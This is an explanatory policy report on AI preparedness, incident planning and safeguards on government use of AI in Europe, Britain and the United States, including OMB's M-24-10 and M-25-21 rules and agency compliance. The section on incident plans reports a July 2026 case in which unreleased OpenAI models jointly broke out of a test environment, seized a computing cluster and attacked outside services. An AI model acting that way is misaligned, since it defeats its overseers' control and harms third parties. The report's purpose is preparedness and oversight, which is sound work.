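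The group's main argument is that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. Europe could build its own frontier models or secure a dependable supply of foreign ones, and the strategy concentrates on foreign supply because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. But a hospital or cyber-defence team that depends on a foreign model could lose it in the middle of a crisis. The danger is real, and Negele and colleagues pointed out that the Biden administration drew up rules, since revoked, that would have limited sales of advanced chips to 18 EU countries, nearly all of them American allies. Europe can rely on a foreign government's guarantee only to the extent that it can enforce it. Negele and colleagues thought the EU had some bargaining power, though not a great deal, because it controls access to its market.

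The third plan is American and deals with AI systems that do AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case in a report the following month. It found empirical support for the claim that companies were getting close to automating their research, including an estimate by METR that AI would do over 99% of research tasks by 2032. The institute was less sure that this automation would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's tests showed its Mythos models rising above the earlier trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August.

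The institute thought "pacing" was too vague to be a policy and proposed a conditional version. The government would specify in advance which automated research activities posed severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research, protection against AI-enabled attacks, or applications of existing models. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. The institute made 23 recommendations to prepare for this.

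| Area | Number of recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A law on incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability |
| Verification | 6 | A data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify |
| Resilience | 2 | Investment in defences against engineered diseases |
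| Extending the American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

### What makes a measure "low-regret"

The institute's staff called these measures "low-regret". The term comes from decision theory, where the regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available to someone who had known the future. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* when the future turns out to be *s*, then

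regret(*a*, *s*) = max *u*(*a*′, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*),

where the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ that were available. A low-regret measure keeps this gap small in every future under consideration. Nobody has to agree on the probabilities, so a minister who expects AGI in 2030 and one who never expects it can support the same measure. But the result depends on which futures they consider and on how honestly they count the costs.

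CFG's *AI Preparedness* does a version of this exercise for Europe. It sets out twenty policies meant to hold up across five futures, from a plateau in progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, uses five criteria instead. A measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

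The label fits the extra money for CAISI. An increase from about $10 million a year to $84 million is large for the centre but tiny for the federal government. If automated research stalled, the staff would still have plenty of work, because current models can already break into computer networks. Voluntary testing does little to slow the use of existing AI, though a careful company that gives testers time and access may release its model later than a rival that refuses. The institute also wants CAISI to advise senior officials and AI companies directly, which may make it harder for the centre to criticise those companies. Both problems are manageable, and in a quiet future the government would regret at most a modest sum of money.

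It fits the export controls less well. American and allied manufacturers would sell less chip-making equipment to China whether or not automated research turned out to be dangerous. The controls could also harm the talks with China that the institute recommends in the same report. Its staff argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time and more leverage. They may be right, but that depends on how China responds.

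### The case against planning around AGI

Uncertain timing makes it hard for finance ministries to budget for these preparations. Negele and colleagues' window is ten years wide, and they allow for earlier dates. They also note that some experts attribute much of the investment in AI to hype, while others avoid the term AGI. Governments could tie preparations to what AI systems do instead of to a date. Negele and colleagues suggest possible triggers for faster decision-making, including models that can work on their own through month-long tasks and evidence of widespread disruption to jobs.

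A stronger objection is that money and staff assigned to a hypothetical system are not available for anything else. EPIC, the think tank that tracks progress on Draghi's recommendations, argued in *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) that AI's economic impact comes mainly from its spread across companies and sectors, and only secondarily from frontier breakthroughs. The Tony Blair Institute warned that governments would fall behind if they focused solely on AI's dangers, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). Blair said that governments must also address those dangers, so his institute's warning is about how they divide their effort.

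People are also already being harmed by attacks that don't require AGI. A ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the National Health Service, delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and elective procedures, according to a January 2026 statement to Parliament by Ian Murray, then Britain's minister for digital government. The attack also contributed to at least one patient's death. Plans for advanced AI can deliberately leave out present harms. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* excludes the environment, child safety and the distribution of AI's gains from its scope, though it calls them urgent.

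This is a good argument against expensive bets on AGI, but it gives little reason not to prepare for emergencies. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer from both today's criminals and future autonomous systems. Only a few precautions, such as emergency powers over a system that its developer has lost control of, depend on AI becoming much more capable, and most of them take little work to draft. The opposite error is to ignore costs. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governments, claims that if transformative AI may come in the near or medium term, virtually anything that improves the odds even marginally "will be cost-justified". A treasury could not use that rule, because it approves every proposal and gives no way to choose between two that need the same engineers.

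### What an incident plan needs

A plan would have to cope with incidents like one in July 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had stolen the models or told them to do this. The police, the cyber-defence agency and the AI testing institute might each have reasonably assumed that another body would take the lead.

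A plan therefore has to put someone in charge before an incident happens, with authority over the departments that would have to act. The British government found in its cyber action plan of January 2026 that responsibilities for cyber risk were "unclear at all levels of government", as The Record reported. In an emergency, officials could lose hours finding out who is allowed to disconnect a system.

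That person needs to hear about the incident quickly, so the law needs to define what companies must report, to whom, and by when. Deadlines in current laws and bills run from 24 hours to 15 days. A report after 15 days can help officials prevent the next incident, but it comes too late to help contain one that is spreading. Companies also need to report near misses in their own laboratories, since the models involved in the July incident were not on sale.

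Powers to act are harder to arrange in a hurry. Officials may need to order a developer to shut down a model, or a data centre to cut off a customer. An order about an open-weight model has to reach whoever is running it. In the EU, regulation passes by qualified majority, but foreign policy and taxation need every government's agreement. Negele and colleagues gave the example of Hungary, which delayed €18 billion of aid to Ukraine with a single veto. A government can avoid such delays by agreeing the powers in advance, along with safeguards such as an automatic expiry date and court review.

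Exercises show whether these preparations work. In a scenario workshop like the one in Ottawa, people discuss what might happen, whereas in an exercise the people who would be on duty have to make decisions under time pressure and with incomplete information. They may find that a phone number is out of date or that two agencies both think they can give the order. Governments have long run such exercises for floods and pandemics.

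Finally, essential services need a backup for when their usual systems fail. When the cyberattack in late November took part of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, benefit payments continued. But claimants could not log in for a fourth day, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian site summarising the Guardian. They could not update their details, and people who had just lost a job, for example, could not make a new claim.

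### What is in force and what governments have announced

In Britain and the United States, few of the recent measures yet oblige anyone to do anything.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
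| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, effective at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Companies set up controls, audits and board oversight |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Announced 4 October 2026 | Recommendations on the federal role within 120 days |
| British AI cyber-defence pilots | Pilots run, extension announced 12 October | Find and fix weaknesses in government systems |
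| British Cabinet committee on AI | Announced 30 November | Prime minister oversees AI policy |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Not yet law | Essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours |
| National Cyber Action Plan (UK) | Publication planned for 9 December | Cyber defences for businesses and the public |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 summit in November 2027 | International principles, including prompt incident reports |

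### Britain: October and November 2026

The October measures extended a programme whose two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses across government systems, as WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported. Ministers also promised to examine stronger legal protections and to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had to act now because the consequences of failure or misuse could become far more serious. The preparation for autonomous AI incidents had no published lead official, deadline or new power.

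Responsibility had shifted in July, when Andy Burnham took office. He broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, moving AI policy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, and cyber policy and government digital services to the culture department. The Record reported that this separated AI security from cyber policy for the first time. Burnham also appointed Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, to chair an AI taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

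An AI-enabled cyberattack falls between these two departments. The Cabinet committee that Burnham announced on 30 November could bring them together, and a prime minister can settle a dispute that a junior official can't. But a committee decides policy, and during an attack someone also has to run the response hour by hour. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that Burnham told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had.

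10 Downing Street listed three reviews after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions: an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. The bill would not automatically cover government services, although one had just gone down. Ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether it should. The duties that Downing Street described fall mainly on organisations that an attack might hit, so a company would not have to report that a model had escaped from a test merely because it had developed the model.

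Internationally, Burnham is relying on the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to conclude at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times reports that he accepted the world could not wait that long to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and half of that time will have passed by the summit.

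Outside judgements of British readiness are mostly unfavourable. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued in October 2023 that the state should build resilience and readiness in at least five areas, beginning with misinformation, and returned to the subject in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026). MPs on the Public Accounts Committee warned that departments had underestimated the threat from cyberattacks, and that it "must not take a devastating attack" on infrastructure to make them act (Civil Service World, *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*). A government witness admitted to "extremely low levels of resilience across departments" in evidence published by the UK Parliament.

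The November attack confirmed some of this. The department took services offline as a precaution, and investigators had found no evidence of stolen personal data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, nevertheless complained that no body was responsible for ensuring that departments met a minimum standard of digital resilience, and that government did not know enough about its own IT spending and assets. Without that knowledge, the new cross-government review will have to start by finding out what IT assets government has. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. This is sensible advice for households, but guaranteeing to the public that payments will continue would be harder.

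### The United States: a voluntary accord and state laws

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, including for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

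This approach to managing risk resembles the way banks organise their internal controls. But none of the four layers involves telling the government about an incident, and a company that ignored the accord would break no law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories did accept outside auditors and agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

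Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to study risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role. It will also review existing ways of reporting AI-related hacks and other incidents, and consider how the government could respond better with the powers it has, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Nothing released by early October gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own standards body, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Clayton, who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited the example of finance,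 where regulators and companies worked out risk models together. Those regulators had legal powers, which his task force so far lacks.

For now, the binding duties come from the states. California's law also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first in any state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company reported what it should have, which is hard for a state official to do from the company's own account.

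State laws are not enough when an incident crosses borders, because state agencies can't direct the federal cyber-defence and intelligence agencies that would have to respond. Two bills in Congress would create national reporting duties. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to disclose whether internal use of a model was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would also cover models that a company uses only internally, including any that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially speed up AI research. Neither bill had become law when Trump ruled out federal regulation of AI in the autumn.

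## Safeguards on governments' own use of AI

The Trump administration has binding rules for its own agencies' use of AI, although the president has ruled out federal regulation of AI companies. An American agency that wants AI to help decide who gets a benefit or who becomes a suspect must first test and assess the system, and must stop using it if it falls short. Many other governments have similar rules. Agencies in several countries have had more trouble showing that they follow such rules than adopting them.

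### What each safeguard is for, and how it fails

An agency can't control AI that it doesn't know it has, so it usually starts with an inventory, a published list of the AI applications it uses or plans to use. Inventories fail mainly by leaving things out. The first American inventories were inconsistent, late and sometimes wrong, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. American inventories still exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A change in reporting can also look like a change in use. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, mostly because it started including research projects, as a spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

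The agency then classifies its uses of AI by risk, so that a tool for summarising meetings doesn't need the same checks as one that flags benefit fraud. A use wrongly classed as low-risk is exempt from most of the later safeguards, and the officials who classify a tool may also be the ones who want to use it.

Agencies assess riskier AI systems before deploying them. Officials write down what the system is for, what could go wrong and whether the data suit the task, then test it in realistic conditions. Assessment is difficult when a vendor keeps its model secret, so that the agency can only send it questions and look at the answers. An assessment can also stop being valid when the agency uses the system for a new purpose. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now tells its branches to share AI models with one another. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties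 group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that the privacy analysis that justified a model for one mission might be entirely different for another.

Human review is meant to catch errors before they affect anyone. It is hard to do well because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion (automation bias), and it takes staff. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his department no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human review at the same event (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).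 Rojas's precautions would limit the damage from an agent that malfunctions or that an attacker takes over, but they would do much less to help a farmer whose application an agent had wrongly rejected.

When a government agency uses AI in a decision about someone, that person needs to be notified and able to appeal to a human. Appeals also reveal errors that the agency's tests missed. But people rarely contest something they don't know about, so an appeal process without notice may get few complaints even if the system makes many mistakes.

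After deployment, the agency has to keep monitoring the system, because its accuracy can fall when the vendor updates the model or the mix of applicants changes. Monitoring fails if nobody recorded how well the system worked at the start, or if nobody has time to look at the results. Someone also needs the power to switch the system off if the problems are serious, which is hard to do once the agency has lost the staff who did the work by hand.

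### The American rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets the rules for federal agencies in numbered memoranda. Under President Biden it issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which created two classes of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply a list of minimum practices to both classes, or stop using the systems until they complied. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a particular use.

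On 3 April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum has a very different tone, requiring agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", but it keeps much of the earlier governance structure. Each agency still needs a chief AI officer and an annual AI inventory, and must publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. Large agencies also still need a governance board.

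The new memorandum merged the two classes into one, "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud, making hiring decisions, and assessing patient risk. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, is developing a program to predict whether a veteran is likely to attempt suicide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

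Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment, including comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor the system's performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
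6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Most of these were also in the Biden administration's rules. The two sets of rules differ mainly in what agencies must do for the people affected and in how easily a use can be removed from the list.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
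|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Who can rule that a use on the presumed list is exempt | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Human review of risks after deployment | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Tests for unequal performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate test, but the assessment must address unlawful discrimination |
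| Notice to people about whom AI led to an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Option to opt out of AI-enabled decisions | Included for rights-impacting AI | Dropped, except in pilots when possible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

The Biden memorandum already used the phrase "principal basis", but agencies also had to report risky uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration dropped this broader test, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A risk score that a caseworker weighs along with ten other documents could easily meet the broader test without being the principal basis for a decision.

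Under both memoranda, a chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system, but only after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

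Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. OMB also stated in M-25-21 that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a badly tested system may have a claim only under another law. Enforcement depends on the agencies themselves, on OMB, and on outsiders who read the inventories. Those outsiders now need to search for different words, because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in most official communications, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

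### Working one use through the steps

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications for 50 jobs and wants a model to score them. Its officials plan to read the 200 highest-scoring applications and choose from those.

Agencies first have to decide whether the use is high-impact. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is, so they must apply the minimum practices unless someone makes a written case for an exemption. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave agencies grounds for one in a memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which concluded that AI for evaluating applicants is usually not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work,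 the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM acknowledged that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, which is also OMB's position.

This reasoning works only for the 200 people whose applications the officials read. The other 1,800 lost their chance because of a score that nobody checked, so for them the score was surely the principal basis of the decision, or even the only one. The officials could meet OPM's condition by reading all 2,000 applications, but at ten minutes each that would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time, and the tool would save them very little. The agencies that would gain the most from screening software are therefore the least likely to qualify for the exemption, if they apply it honestly.

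Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clarity of OPM's guidance but called its treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" of a wider problem. A tool can summarise candidates and recommend some of them, greatly affecting who gets the job, without being subject to any of the minimum practices.

If the agency accepts that its use is high-impact, it must then test the model. It could run the model on applications from earlier years and compare the scores with the judgements of human panels. If a vendor won't reveal how the model works, OMB allows the agency to test it by submitting examples. The impact assessment must then state the expected benefit, such as faster federal hiring, which takes an average of 87 days according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. It must also cover costs, data quality, and effects on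 privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

Once the model is in use, the agency trains its recruiters to interpret the scores and checks whether the scores shift after a software update. A rejected applicant should be able to get a human review, when appropriate. But M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to tell applicants that a model scored them. M-24-10 would have required the agency to notify people when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them, so more of them would have known to ask for a review.

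The agency must stop using the model if it can't meet a requirement and has no waiver. It could instead run the model as a pilot, with the chief AI officer's certification, and postpone most of the work of meeting the requirements. This makes sense for a trial on one vacancy. But the memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and some government projects remain pilots for a long time.

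### How far American agencies complied

The agencies did fairly well at first, when they had to appoint people and publish plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) used only information public by 20 October 2024 to check whether each of 266 agencies had named a chief AI officer, published a compliance plan and asked Congress for money. It found that 86% of large agencies had submitted a plan or a written statement about their use of AI, but only 12% of the agencies covered by an earlier executive order had published the plans it required.

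The plans gave less detail on safeguards. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI. Twenty-five reported that they were developing guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight mechanisms, and 9 explained how they put them into practice. Agencies were also short of time and money. Of the chief AI officers they had publicly named, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and 65% of agencies had not specifically requested funding for AI in their 2025 budget documents.

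The study covers only what agencies published, not what they did. An agency may have a governance body that never meets, or good safeguards that it left out of its plan. The researchers also collected their data six weeks before the minimum practices were due. The next round of plans, under M-25-21, was due by 30 September 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20 when it reported on them.

In April 2026, OMB published a combined inventory of 3,611 AI uses from 41 agencies, up almost 70% in a year. Agencies classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. In 2024, they had classed 351 uses (about 16%) as rights- and safety-impacting.

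Agencies differ greatly in how they classify their AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447. Some of this gap reflects differences in their work, since a hospital system makes more decisions about individual patients than a research funder does. But a department responsible for public health and health insurance seems unlikely to have only two high-impact uses.

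Agencies ruled that another 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact were not, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to answer. Her test would bring many more systems under the rules, including some that matter little, so an agency would need lighter requirements for those.

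Agencies appear to have kept a high-impact label on most of their risky systems when the rules changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those with the older risk labels kept a high-impact label, while 32 lost it. The 32 included machine learning that triages threats for FBI field offices, and nine of them were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses without an older risk label gained a high-impact one.

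The record on the safeguards is poor. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, gives these totals for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
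| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

A blank means only that an agency didn't answer, not that it skipped the safeguard. The 445 also include systems that agencies had not yet deployed, for which some of the work was not yet due, and the file may lack updates that agencies made around the deadline. Brookings looked only at deployed systems, a fairer test, and still found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have done much more than they reported, but the public can't tell.

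The minimum practices became compulsory on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others, so the threat of a shutdown seems to have had some effect there. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA also claimed compliance, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review of its one high-impact system. The Environmental Protection Agency was still checking its uses.

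The deadline no longer applied to some other systems because agencies stopped classifying them as high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This was probably reasonable, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records management system.

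Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, which are among the departments with the most power over individuals, had neither updated their inventories nor replied to FedScoop. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces or other biometric data against a database. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse for missing a deadline everyone had known about. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

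FedScoop found that very few agencies were using waivers. One was the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department apparently didn't need the waiver, because it had classed the tool as not high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because reclassifying a tool is easier, although agencies may instead be able to meet the requirements. Reclassification exempts a tool from all seven practices at once, while a waiver covers only the practices it names and must be recertified every year.

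DHS has since adopted a broader waiver in a revised directive that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer can now waive "any requirement" in the directive, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant colleagues and document the reasons. By contrast, the National Archives lets its chief AI officer waive OMB's practices only in "exceptional circumstances", National Law Review reported.

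Bowman told FedScoop that a rule "with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that waivers under the directive need no independent review or notice to Congress, and never expire. The directive does require each waiver to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS can skip OMB's minimum practices only on OMB's terms. The department's own prohibitions are easier to waive, including those on relying solely on AI to make an arrest or deny a benefit, and on improper large-scale surveillance. In the month the directive took effect, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a DHS agency, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive, but that check offers less protection if one official can waive the directive.

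### Other countries

Other countries also have more policies than working controls. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 36 of its member countries for its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). Germany and the United States did not take part. All 36 had some kind of guardrail, but few had the more practical ones.

| Control on government AI | Countries out of 36 |
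|---|---|
| Guidelines, principles or other soft measures | 30 |
| Formal requirements | 25 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committee | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Formal transparency standard | 11 |
| Citizen feedback or complaint mechanism | 8 |
| Open register of algorithms | 6 |

The OECD suggested that assessments before deployment are more common than audits because officials can add them to existing approval and purchasing procedures. An audit requires staff to return to a system after its launch, when the project team may have moved on. Yet only an audit or continued monitoring can detect a decline in a system's performance. The OECD also warned of "audit washing", where a weak audit creates false confidence, and of review committees that can advise but not decide.

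The survey covers 2023 and 2024, so it probably understates what European countries do now. Many governments told the OECD they were developing further controls, some to comply with the EU's AI Act. The survey also records whether a control exists in a country, which is little evidence of how many agencies use it.

Canada has one of the stricter systems. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system, and they publish the results. Outsiders can therefore read the reasoning behind a Canadian system, whereas M-25-21 only requires American agencies to document their assessments. The Canadian duty applies only to automated decision systems, so it may be unclear whether it covers a tool that merely advises an official. The phrase "principal basis" raises the same kind of question in the American rules. Britain has concentrated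 on transparency, with standard public records that describe the algorithmic tools departments use. The OECD ranked Britain among the consistently high performers on government AI, partly because of such transparency measures.

A transparency rule can produce documents that few people can use, as has happened in Australia. Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI and update it at least once a year. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society tested the policy by first looking for the statements with simple internet searches, as an ordinary citizen might. They then worked through official lists of agencies and compared the statements they had found with the government's standard.

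The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy may cover, although the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considers some of them outside its scope. Very few statements had the clear, direct link that the agency recommends. Some were informative, but others left out compulsory items even though the bodies that published them used AI. The researchers recommended a single website for all the statements, an explicit list of the bodies that must publish one, and consequences for those that don't. They also wanted a standard that a statement made up of empty phrases would not meet.

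Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a list of who must comply, and even the researchers and the responsible agency disagreed about the 30 missing statements. The American inventories have a similar weakness, because each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact.

The Australian government has dropped two measures that might have helped. It promised an expert advisory body on AI, spent almost A$200,000 searching for members, and scrapped the body a few months after announcing it. In 2025 it also abandoned plans for ten mandatory guardrails on the development and use of AI.

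### Do safeguards slow useful adoption?

Caution also has drawbacks. If an AI tool could process disability claims in a week instead of three months, each month an agency spends on paperwork before adopting it keeps people who need the money waiting longer. OPM found that agencies were being "overly cautious" about AI in hiring, with many treating any use of it as high-impact, and argued that failing to adopt AI might be harming the efficiency and quality of recruitment. Brookings also found a risk-averse culture in federal agencies, where technologists without a supportive boss tended to choose safer, more conventional methods. The OECD lists failure to adopt AI as a risk, and warned that strong guardrails can stall innovation when a government lacks the skills and data to go with them.

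These drawbacks are real, but the evidence that the safeguards cause much of the delay is weak. The 87 days that OPM cited is how long federal hiring takes now, not how much time testing a hiring tool would add. Reported uses of AI rose by almost 70% in a year when agencies were supposed to be preparing for the minimum practices, although better reporting accounts for part of the increase. About seven in eight of those uses were not high-impact, so the practices did not apply to them.

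Agencies mostly blamed things other than OMB's rules. In the compliance plans that the Stanford HAI team read, the most common barriers to responsible use of AI included a lack of resources, expertise and technical infrastructure. An agency might hesitate to criticise OMB's rules in a document written for OMB, but Brookings interviewed current and former federal technologists and reached similar conclusions. It also listed low public trust as an obstacle and included greater transparency among its remedies.

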